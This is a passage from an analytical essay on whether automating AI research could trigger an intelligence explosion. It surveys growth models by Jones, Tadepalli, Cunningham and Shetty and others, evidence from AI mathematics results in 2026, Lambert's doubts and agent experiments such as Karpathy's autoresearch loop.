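progress per year = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

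Here *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower they partly repeat each other's efforts. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = *δ* × *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows because *A*, which is in the denominator, keeps rising. Most fields have kept up their pace only by employing more and more researchers.

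AI could remove the need to hire, because when a new version of a system does the same work with half the computing power, the same computers can run twice as many copies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what follows if AI does all the research, so that *L* is the stock of computers multiplied by *A*. The growth rate then has *A*^*λ* in the numerator and *A*^*β* in the denominator, so growth speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β*. Researchers call the ratio *λ* ÷ *β* the returns to research effort, or *r*.

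If *r* is 2, doubling the total research done so far makes the software four times as efficient, so the next doubling takes less time. If *r* is 0.5, the same doubling makes the software only 1.4 times as efficient, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate.

Alan Chan, who led the paper on measuring automation discussed earlier, later wrote a broader assessment with computer scientists and economists, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one of them to 0.38.

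They then calculate what follows from the averages over the three areas, *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Nobody expects the doublings to continue for ever, but Ord thinks such a model can still be useful if it fits for a while before something else takes over.

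The average *λ* is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. This is suspicious because people working in parallel should duplicate some of each other's work. Some gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say it would make *r* too high, but that leaving out improvements made after the main training run would make *r* too low.

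Ord adds that the time each round of improvement takes also limits progress, regardless of the supply of ideas. If that time has a fixed minimum, progress can't become infinitely fast, however large the improvements are. Large training runs can currently take three months or more. Developers can improve a model between large runs, but it isn't clear by how much. Epoch AI has proposed a further correction for research that people or machines can't do in parallel. When each step depends on the result of the last, even a million workers can't do all the steps at once.

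### Many weak researchers and one strong one

A more basic problem is that *L* is a single number. Jones's model adds all researchers together, so enough researchers can make up for any lack of quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

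The same assumption rules out, without evidence, the possibility that a lack of fluid intelligence could stop AI from automating research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if the company had systems as good as human experts that cost no more to run than today's. If those systems couldn't handle anything unfamiliar, and each did only a thousandth of a researcher's work, they would still do the work of 20,000 researchers, several times the staff of a leading company. In the model, greater efficiency eventually makes up for any exchange rate between AI and human researchers, however low, so the model can't represent a case in which all 20 million copies are stuck on the same problem.

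Chan and colleagues concede that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They argue that *r* might therefore be higher than the estimates, since improvements in quality would be worth more than the model allows. That is fair, but running more copies of the same system would then be worth less.

### How human-only tasks limit research

Tadepalli replaces the single quantity of research with a range of tasks. AI can do some of them, and the rest are human-only tasks. How much research gets done then depends on three things:

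- the share of tasks that AI can do, *a*, which Tadepalli calls capability
- the amount of automated labour, which is the computing power that runs AI researchers multiplied by their compute efficiency
- the ease of substituting one task for another, *s*

Benjamin Jones, another economist, picks out much the same three factors in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025).

When *s* is near 0, extra work on some research tasks does almost nothing to make up for a shortage of work on others. When *s* is 1 or more, enough extra work can make up for almost any shortage. Tadepalli assumes a value between 0 and 1. The baseline of 0.61 comes from a model of automation in the wider economy, because nobody has measured *s* for AI research.

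Now suppose that automated labour is unlimited. Human researchers can leave every task that AI can do and spend all their time on the rest. Even so, the amount of research cannot exceed

cap = (1 − *a*)^(−1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) × the amount people could do alone

Suppose *a* = 0.9. If *s* is near 0, research goes only as fast as its slowest part. People used to spend a tenth of their time on the human-only tasks and can now spend all of it there, so those tasks get ten times as much work and the cap is 10. If *s* is 0.61, the abundant work on the other tasks partly makes up for the limited human work, and the cap is about 370.

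| Share of tasks AI can do | Cap when *s* is near 0 | Cap when *s* = 0.5 | Cap when *s* = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 134,000 |

The cap is very sensitive to *s*. At 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range, automating 90% of tasks would allow a rise of more than 700,000 times. Two people could therefore agree completely about which tasks AI can do and still disagree about how much human judgement will hold AI research back.

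With a limited supply of automated labour, research stays below the cap. If *a* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.61, having 100 times as much automated labour as human labour multiplies the amount of research by about 68. Having 1,000 times as much multiplies it by about 210.

These figures also assume that any researcher can do any human-only task. Output reaches the cap of 10 only if everyone who used to write code or run experiments moves into the tenth of the work that AI cannot do. If that work is choosing research directions, many of them may be bad at it. In the extreme case, where only the people who already chose directions can do so and *s* is near 0, automating the other 90% of tasks would not raise output. Tadepalli's model drops the assumption that enough students can replace Radford only for AI, and still treats human researchers as interchangeable.

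### Two conditions for an explosion

In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if human-only tasks shrink fast enough as a share of research, which raises the cap, and compute efficiency improves fast enough to supply the labour needed to make use of a higher cap.

If only efficiency improves, companies get more automated labour for the tasks that AI can already do, but the human-only tasks limit the overall pace of research. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same number of automated researchers has to cover all of them. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows when the workforce is fixed.

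Tadepalli turns each condition into a ratio that has to be above 1:

efficiency returns = growth of compute efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − *s*) × growth of research effort)

The efficiency returns are the *r* of the Jones model, applied to the cost of running AI systems, while the capability returns are new. If either ratio stays below 1, progress eventually slows, no matter how high the other is.

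In Tadepalli's model, some work always remains for people, but an explosion can still happen if that remainder keeps shrinking quickly enough. Forethought's earlier argument, by contrast, starts from AI systems that can handle the whole development cycle.

### Tadepalli's estimates

Tadepalli estimates the two ratios from recent trends and then repeats the calculation 200,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

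| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency is the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the simulations. On these numbers, the main obstacle is the cost of running AI researchers, and the range of tasks they can do is growing more than fast enough.

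The efficiency estimate compares growth in compute efficiency, about 2.5 times a year, with growth in staff at leading companies, about 2.4 times. But the sources for the compute efficiency figure give rates that differ by a factor of more than ten. One study infers from the prices of openly available models that software improvements cut the cost of reaching a fixed score on hard science questions to about a third each year. Another, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, finds that most past improvements in training work only at large scale, and that those that work at any scale raised efficiency only 2.6 times over eleven years.

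If computing power stopped growing and only improvements of that last kind continued, the efficiency returns would be about 0.1, far too low for an explosion. However, companies may have found improvements that suit large computers because they kept buying larger computers. Researchers with a fixed stock of computers would look for different improvements.

### Why the capability estimate depends on task length

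If the capability estimate is right, it undermines the view that AI research is waiting for a general learner, because existing methods are already reducing the human-only share quickly enough. But nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, let alone a yearly record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli works the figure out from METR's time horizons instead:

1. Take the 96 METR tasks for which people's completion times are known, and use them to estimate how research hours divide between short and long tasks.
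2. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
3. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days. Attribute 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to bigger computers.
4. On the fitted curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that was still human-only.

The second step matters most for fluid intelligence because it ranks tasks only by length. An experienced researcher might take ten minutes to decide whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery, so the calculation assumes AI automated that decision years ago. It counts a long but routine task as harder. METR's tasks also leave out much of the work that people expect to stay human.

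The fourth step assumes that the human-only share shrinks by the same proportion every time, with no minimum. This is close to assuming that no task permanently needs fluid intelligence, so the estimate of 3.45 can't be used as evidence for that claim.

The data for long tasks are also thin. The curve depends on 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Applying it to the recent horizon of about 40 hours would mean that AI can do about 96% of research work, measured in human hours. But according to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. The two measures differ, because a time horizon requires success only half the time. Tadepalli's formula also uses the horizon's growth, not its level. Still, the curve is so far off about how much research AI can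 do now that it is a weak guide to how quickly AI will be able to do the rest.

Tadepalli also counts doing a task better as a gain in efficiency, so a system with better research judgement than any person would appear in the model as a cheaper one. A greater quantity of work can therefore still make up for lower quality within each task.

### What a permanent human-only share would mean

If instead some tasks need fluid intelligence and AI never acquires enough of it to do them, the share *a* stops rising somewhere below 1. Tadepalli does not work through this case, but its outcome follows from the same equations.

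1. If *a* has a maximum below 1, so does the cap.
2. The amount of research can then rise only to some fixed multiple of what people can do alone.
3. In Jones's equation, a fixed amount of research produces slower growth as *A* rises.
4. Progress can therefore speed up a great deal, but it cannot keep accelerating.

Suppose that *λ* and *β* are both 1, that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at first, and that research jumps straight to its cap. With a cap of 10, about 15 months of progress at the old pace would take just under six months. With a cap of 370, more than three years of progress would take six and a half months. In both cases growth would then be back at its original rate and still falling, so the gain would be large but not self-sustaining.

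So fluid intelligence could be necessary for self-sustaining acceleration but unnecessary for a sudden, very large advance. Whether self-sustaining acceleration requires it depends on numbers nobody knows. If 0.1% of the work permanently needs people, the cap is 1,000 when *s* is near 0 but about 49 million when *s* is 0.61. Physical limits or a shortage of computing power would almost certainly stop progress before it reached the higher cap.

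The share of tasks that only humans can do may also shrink, even if it looks permanent. Companies might replace some of these tasks with large-scale search, or the one-off gain might include the discovery of an efficient learner. In either case, the cap would rise again.

### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power needed to run the automated researchers, but not what they would need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. It might, if researchers design their tests carefully and choose the most informative ones. But if every good idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of computing power, a shortage of computers would stop an intelligence explosion even if AI could do every task.

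Whitfill and Wu studied 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when researchers' pay rose relative to the price of computing. If companies can easily replace people with computers, computing power per employee should have risen by a larger percentage than relative pay. It did, and they estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power at 2.58. A value above 1 means that labour can replace computing power well enough for an intelligence explosion to remain possible.

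The answer changes if experiments have to be nearly as large as the models companies are building. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power, so a company with much more computing power may not be able to run any more experiments. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. No amount of extra thinking would then replace an experiment. More efficient software wouldn't help either, since it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and full-sized models by the same proportion. An explosion would be possible only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set one off without AI.

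Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This implies that the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the main quantities in the second estimate. They say the assumption could be badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments and other unreleased work, and only 10% to final training runs.

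Computing power is a separate limit from human-only tasks, but the two probably interact. A researcher who can tell from a small test what will happen at full scale needs fewer large tests. AI systems that lack that judgement, whether it comes from fluid intelligence or long experience, will get less research out of the same computing power than systems that have it.

### An acceleration confined to AI research

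So far *A* has stood for progress in AI generally. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide what AI can do into narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop:

better algorithms → greater skill at improving algorithms → better algorithms

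If this loop is strong enough, algorithms improve faster and faster whatever happens to broad capabilities, which might improve more slowly because they depend on something else, such as data that companies can collect only from the real world. Cunningham and colleagues point out that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, and they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The narrow acceleration would probably reach other work that computers can check, including much of mathematics and programming.

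A system could score badly on tests of fluid intelligence, which measure how well it adapts to unfamiliar situations, and still drive a narrow acceleration if improving algorithms mostly takes skills it already has. Its failures elsewhere would show that the acceleration had not spread, but would not rule out a narrow one.

A narrow acceleration might also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt", in which AI quickly improves some parts of a system and leaves others unchanged. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further work on that process can save at most another $500,000. Some parts also have a limit on how much they can improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at best become twice as fast.

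Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and to help less with designing new kinds of models. Agents might be good at improving benchmark scores but poor at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new environments. But an agent trying to improve a score might find such a breakthrough by chance, which would speed up AI research more broadly.

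They also estimate whether the feedback is already strong enough. It is if the product of three numbers is more than 1: how much additional research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise capability, and how much a more capable model adds to research. From past trends, the first is about 1. The second is about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The third therefore has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must add more than about 15% to research effort.

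The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if research productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff estimated for themselves, each point added only about 9%. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's output, whereas research depends on computing power as well. But 9% is an average, and each point has probably been adding more as models improve.

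This is compatible with Tadepalli's 49%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI adds now, while people still do much of the work. Tadepalli asks what would happen if current trends continued until automated labour mattered far more than it does today.

### Chan and colleagues' assessment

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that a software-driven explosion is a real possibility. They consider four obstacles: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes. They think the evidence suggests that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and have no direct evidence on slow processes.

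Data may be less of a problem in AI research than in other fields. At the current pace, internet text is on course to run short after 2028, but agents can test changes to AI systems and learn from the results. Useful feedback in biology often takes longer and costs more.

For hard-to-automate tasks, Chan and colleagues rely mainly on a theoretical result by Tom Davidson and colleagues. It shows that automation could cause an explosion despite bottlenecks if it advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware research. The result supports an explosion from software alone less strongly. Chan and colleagues also say that they have no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest, so they leave the question of fluid intelligence open.

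They also make the intuitive argument that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked a tenth as fast, so a large increase in either should speed it up. But losing nine-tenths of the researchers would reduce the work on every task, while adding AI increases it only on the tasks that AI can do. Losing researchers could therefore slow progress much more than adding AI would speed it up.

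They conclude that a software explosion is consistent with the evidence. They accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the necessary level, citing Cunningham and colleagues, but think newer systems are probably getting close. This is a good case that an explosion is possible, but it doesn't establish how likely one is, because diminishing returns, the best-measured obstacle, is only one of the four.

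### What forecasters expected

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a small study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on general subjects, gave 8%.

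METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked only eight experts and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025). They also asked how the forecasts would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median forecast rose to 18%, but the experts' hardly moved, from 20% to 20.5%. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

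The experts saw a large difference between AI that can complete long projects and AI that can fully replace researchers. This fits the view that a few remaining human tasks can delay the rest, but the group was so small that the medians could easily have been different. The forecasts also date from August 2025, before most of the recent growth in time horizons.

The event they were forecasting is much smaller than an explosion. It requires two years of progress at three times the earlier pace, and growth in spending on computers counts towards it, so it could happen without self-sustaining acceleration. But a one-off gain in software might not be enough by itself. Under the earlier example's assumptions, growth slows so quickly that even a cap of 370 would give only about four years of progress in two.

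## A model of agents that can find only the easier improvements

Jones's equation puts all progress into one quantity, *A*, so a hundred small fixes count the same as one deep idea that saves as much computing power. The difference matters if agents can make the small fixes but never have the deep idea. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. Each apple is a possible improvement, such as faster code or a better training method, and higher apples are harder for agents to find. People can reach the whole tree, while agents can reach only the lower branches but pick more apples for the same money.

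This model has a fixed stock of improvements, each of which can be found only once, whereas research in Tadepalli's model brings new tasks every period.

### What agents leave behind

Let *m* be the agents' reach, meaning the share of all improvements that they are able to find. A company spends *x* on people and *y* on agents. For each unit of money, people search at speed *u* and agents at speed *v*. Then

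share still unfound = *m* × e^(−*ux* − *vy*) + (1 − *m*) × e^(−*ux*)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The part before the plus sign covers improvements that both people and agents can find, so spending on either shrinks it. The part after the plus sign covers improvements that only people can find, so spending on agents leaves it unchanged. The exponentials describe a random search, in which each further unit of money finds the same proportion of whatever remains within reach.

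Suppose that agents can reach 60% of improvements and search ten times as fast as people for the same money, so *m* = 0.6, *u* = 1 and *v* = 10. The company should start with agents. It should switch to people once the improvements within the agents' reach are only a tenth of all those left, because searching ten times as fast then no longer makes up for searching a tenth of the tree. That happens when

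*y* = (1 ÷ *v*) × ln[*m*(*v* − *u*) ÷ ((1 − *m*)*u*)] = 0.1 × ln 13.5 ≈ 0.26

At that point, 44% of improvements are still unfound. Spending the same money on people would have left 77% unfound. Spending another 0.26 units on agents would reduce the unfound share only from 44% to 40%, while spending it on people would reduce the share to 34%.

| Total spending | Left by people alone | Left by agents alone | Left by agents first, then people |
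|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 77% | 44% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 40% | 35% |
| 0.92 | 40% | 40% | 23% |
| 2 | 14% | 40% | 8% |

People working alone catch up with agents working alone at about 0.92 units. Cunningham and Shetty interpret METR's time horizon as roughly this crossover point, the amount of work at which a person and an agent make equal progress for the same money. On what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, they put the agents of March 2026 at about a week of professional work on leading algorithms in one passage and about a month in another. A second run of the same agent adds less than the first because it searches branches that the first has mostly cleared. An agent will therefore look much more capable on code that only people have worked on than on code that other agents have already improved.

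### Why the gain comes only once

After the switch, people reduce the unfound share by the same proportion per unit of spending as they did before the agents arrived. In the example, the share halves with every 0.69 units. On a logarithmic scale, human progress before and after the agents forms two parallel lines with a sudden drop between them. A company that used agents keeps a constant lead of 0.55 units of spending over one that didn't.

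The older models predict something different because they assume AI either makes every researcher faster or adds researchers. Both raise the pace of research for as long as the AI is in use. An agent that can find only the easier improvements moves the starting point forward but doesn't change the pace.

A better agent brings another jump. If the next one can reach 80% of improvements, the company should use it until about 22% of them remain. Cunningham and Shetty expect these jumps to blur together because companies often release new models and change their scaffolds. A series of separate gains could then look like steady acceleration, even if each new agent's wider reach came from human work and bigger computers.

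The model also shows why counting the improvements agents find can exaggerate the difference they make. With 0.26 units for agents and 1 unit for people, agents alone would find 56% of improvements, people alone would find 63%, and the two together would find 84%. Agents therefore add about 20 percentage points, because people would have found many of the same improvements anyway.

### When improvements raise the next agent's reach

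Cunningham and Shetty's second version of the model adds feedback from the improvements to the next agent. Each generation of agents finds everything within its reach, while people find some of the rest. The next generation's reach then depends on everything found so far:

next reach = *k* × (total found − minimum)

The minimum is how much people must discover before anyone can build a useful agent at all, and *k* is how far each further improvement raises the reach. Progress sustains itself without new human discoveries if

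*k* × density > 1

Density is the number of improvements per unit of height around the agents' current reach. If the reach rises a little, the agents find the improvements between the old reach and the new one, and those raise the reach again. When *k* × density is above 1, each rise is larger than the one before.

Suppose that *k* is 2 and a new agent reaches 5 points higher than the last. If the density of improvements is 0.8 points' worth per point of height, the agent finds 4 points' worth, which raise the next agent's reach by 8 points. The rise after that is 12.8. With a density of 0.4, the rises are 5, 4, 3.2 and so on, and their total never exceeds 25 points. The agents are equally good at using what they find in both cases, and only the density of improvements differs.

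Cunningham and Shetty's condition counts every improvement at a given height, but their own equations imply that it should count only those that people have not yet found, since finding one again adds nothing. If people have already found half of the improvements just above the agents' limit, *k* × density has to be more than 2. An acceleration is therefore harder to start in a heavily researched field than in a neglected one.

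If the tree of improvements is dense enough, stored skill alone could produce a self-sustaining acceleration. Each agent would need only to find improvements slightly beyond those its predecessor could find, and developers would then train the results into the next agent. The hundredth agent might do work far beyond the first one's abilities and still be poor at anything unlike its training.

This process would stall at a level of difficulty where there were few improvements to find. If nearly all the remaining improvements depended on a new paradigm, each new agent's gain in ability to find harder improvements would shrink, however many agents a company ran. People could restart the process, because their discoveries also help the next agent find harder improvements. An AI system with enough fluid intelligence to find those improvements directly could restart it too. In this model, the need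 for fluid intelligence therefore depends on whether there are gaps in difficulty between the easier improvements and the harder ones, and how wide they are.

Nobody has measured the density of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty offer the feedback version of the model as a proof of concept, and guess that agents will find plenty to improve in prompts and scaffolds, where trying an idea takes little time or money. They expect fewer easy improvements in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from bulk text, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

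That last example shows that "height" is ambiguous. In the model, an improvement is low if an agent can find it, whatever the reason. Some improvements may be high because they take insight, and others because the experiments are expensive. More fluid intelligence might help agents find the first kind, while cheaper computing power would make the second kind easier to find. The model is also hard to refute, because any improvement an agent finds counts as low by definition. Researchers can test it only if they rank improvements by difficulty before the agents try them.

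### Assumptions that could change the result

Search in the model is undirected, so people keep searching the lower branches after agents have cleared them. Cunningham and Shetty say it isn't clear whether letting people direct their attention would change much, but it could. If people had been dividing their effort evenly over the whole tree, they could now put all of it into the top 40% and search there 2.5 times as fast, so the jump would come with a lasting increase in pace. The models of human-only tasks give the same multiple of 2.5 when AI does 60% of the work and one task can't substitute for another.

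The model also assumes that human discoveries don't create new easy improvements. But a new network design usually leaves many settings to adjust, which is work that agents do well. If every human discovery created two easy improvements, progress would run at three times the human rate for as long as people kept making discoveries.

Finally, the agents in the model replace human work but don't help people do their own. Cunningham and Shetty expect replacement to matter more than assistance in the long run, but they aren't sure which matters more now. If AI assistance made people search 1.5 times as fast, human progress after the jump would also be 1.5 times as fast as before.

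Relaxing these assumptions would make agents more valuable and could turn a one-time jump into a permanently faster pace. But because people would still set that pace, it would keep rising only if the help they got from AI also kept improving.

Other simplifications favour the agents. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and it treats each improvement as separate, although real improvements can conflict. Cunningham and Shetty describe their tree as a simplified version of a search across a hilly landscape, and suggest that agents are good at climbing the nearest hill but worse at finding a higher one far away. An agent that keeps climbing the nearest hill may have to undo much of its work to reach a higher one.

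### Tao's low walls and the mathematics of 2026

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described much the same pattern in mathematics. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared research to climbing cliffs of unknown height in the dark. He likened AI tools to machines that could jump two metres. They had cleared the lowest cliffs and might clear a few more after the next big advance.

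Tao was thinking of the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. AI had helped solve about fifty of them. Almost all of these had attracted hardly any published work, and the typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. Three separate attempts to solve all the remaining problems with leading models then produced no further solutions by AI alone. Tao said that in systematic studies, an AI tool solved any given problem only 1 or 2% of the time.

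This matches the apple-picking model well, in which a burst of solutions is followed by very little until a better agent arrives. A mathematician quoted in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved problems for testing AI, also expects batches of solutions with each new model and long quiet periods in between. Patel drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same facts, that once AI reaches a certain level, a company can run enough copies to solve every problem at that level, which people could never do. Tao agreed that AI excels at breadth. The easier improvements may add up to more than the hardest ones anyone could make.

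By the autumn, AI was solving more than the easier problems. It had disproved Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture in May, and on 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results cover 372 of about 4,000 problems given to the model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%, and at least three of the problems are of the highest theoretical interest. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so most did not take enormous searches.

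However, the agents' reach is still limited. In the same release, about nine in ten of the attempted problems had no result. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI systems on 68 problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, wrote in October that many problems once thought difficult are now solved quickly, but that most at the current frontier remain unsolved even with massive computing power.

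The 3% needs careful interpretation because Bloom chose from the problems left after people and earlier AI systems had solved the easier ones. Every success removes a problem from the list, so scores on the remainder can stay low while AI becomes much more capable. A test whose problems stay the same gives better evidence. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, researchers ran 32 attempts with GPT-5 on a set of very hard problems with known answers. The share it had solved at least once levelled off, as it would if the model's reach were fixed, and even adding many runs of other models would probably not have taken it past 70%. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the same benchmark in September 2026, so the limit on the models of 2025 moved within about a year.

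It is harder to establish whether agents moved past that point by gaining new ideas or by having more old ones to combine. Tao told Patel that in the best journals, existing methods typically deal with about 80% of a problem and the author has to invent something for the rest. As of March, Tao had not seen AI do that last part. The unit distance result used tools from a distant branch of mathematics. Nobody had successfully applied them to the problem before, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). A very large store of knowledge could explain such a connection. But in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), Sahai writes from experience of working with AI systems that they already produce "beautiful new ideas" that go well beyond impressive calculation. If so, problems that need a new idea aren't permanently out of AI's reach,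 at least where a computer can check the answer.

Mathematics also offers evidence on whether one discovery makes others easier. Within weeks of the unit distance result, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures. An AI discovery had made a human one easier, which the apple-picking model doesn't allow for. But Willison quotes Tao's September warning that AI is using up good open problems faster than mathematicians can replace them.

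None of this tests the feedback version, because proving a theorem does not in itself build a better model. The agents' reach in mathematics rose because companies trained stronger systems, using human ideas, bigger computers and help from earlier AI. We can't tell from the mathematical record how much each contributed.

### Lambert's argument from friction

Lambert doubts a fast takeoff. He says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop that keeps running without losing efficiency, with each gain leading to a bigger one. He expects friction at every stage to break these conditions and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

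Lambert's main objection is that agents optimise one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with a lower error on its training text isn't always more useful to its users. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. Automatic searches for better network designs never changed his job, though many people expected them to transform the field when he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022. In the apple-picking model, the low apples are the easier improvements, and he thinks they are worth less than they seem because somebody still has to make them work together.

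Each additional agent also contributes less than the last. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people have to supervise them. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but Lambert doubts that many could think of 300 tasks a day. He expects AI systems that direct other agents to have the same problem. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, returns diminish because agents run out of improvements they can find, but the limits Lambert describes would apply even if many such improvements remained.

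Company politics is a smaller obstacle. Early automated work might cost less than $1 million a day, but leaders are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of computing power as they like.

These are credible reasons to expect losses, and they come from someone who trains language models. But a loop can lose a lot and still accelerate. In the earlier example, where *k* × density was 1.6, agents could waste up to 37% of each gain before the rises began to shrink. If the product were 1.1, a 10% loss would stop the acceleration. Lambert gives no estimate of either number, so his argument supports slower progress more strongly than it supports linear progress.

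He also wrote in March 2026 that it was hard to imagine language models taking another big step, and that it was unclear what they would master that year beyond coding and operating computers through typed commands. They took such a step in mathematics over the following months. His doubt about new paradigms is harder to dismiss. He expects AI to make the industry extremely good at improving what it already has, but worries that this won't produce the shifts needed for new kinds of AI, such as systems that go on learning after training. If the easier improvements run out before those shifts, automated research could be very productive for years and still not achieve them.

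## Experiments in which agents improve a fixed score

Lambert expects AI to become extremely good at improving what already exists, and this is one of the easier parts of the dispute to test. An experimenter chooses a number that a computer can measure, such as how long a program takes to train a small model, and leaves agents to improve it. Several companies have done this, and some have compared the agents with skilled people.

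### The loop and why it suits skilled agents

Nearly all of these experiments run the same loop. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) spells out the version for tuning how a neural network trains:

1. The agent proposes a change to the settings.
2. It trains the network with the change in place.
3. It measures the result.
4. It keeps the change if the score has improved, discards it if not, and goes back to step 1.

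A system that has a lot of stored skill and can work at low cost is well suited to this loop. Proposing a change takes broad knowledge of what has worked elsewhere, which language models have, and testing it is mostly coding. The system then uses the score to decide whether to keep the change. As in any search, running many inexpensive trials can make up for poor judgment about which changes to try.

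Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch" is the clearest example. In March 2026 Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, left an agent to improve code that trains a model the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days. Each took about five minutes on one GPU, the type of chip used to train most AI models. Cunningham and Shetty report that about 20 of the changes helped, and that together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. The agent therefore needed roughly 35 experiments, or three hours on one GPU, to find each change that helped.

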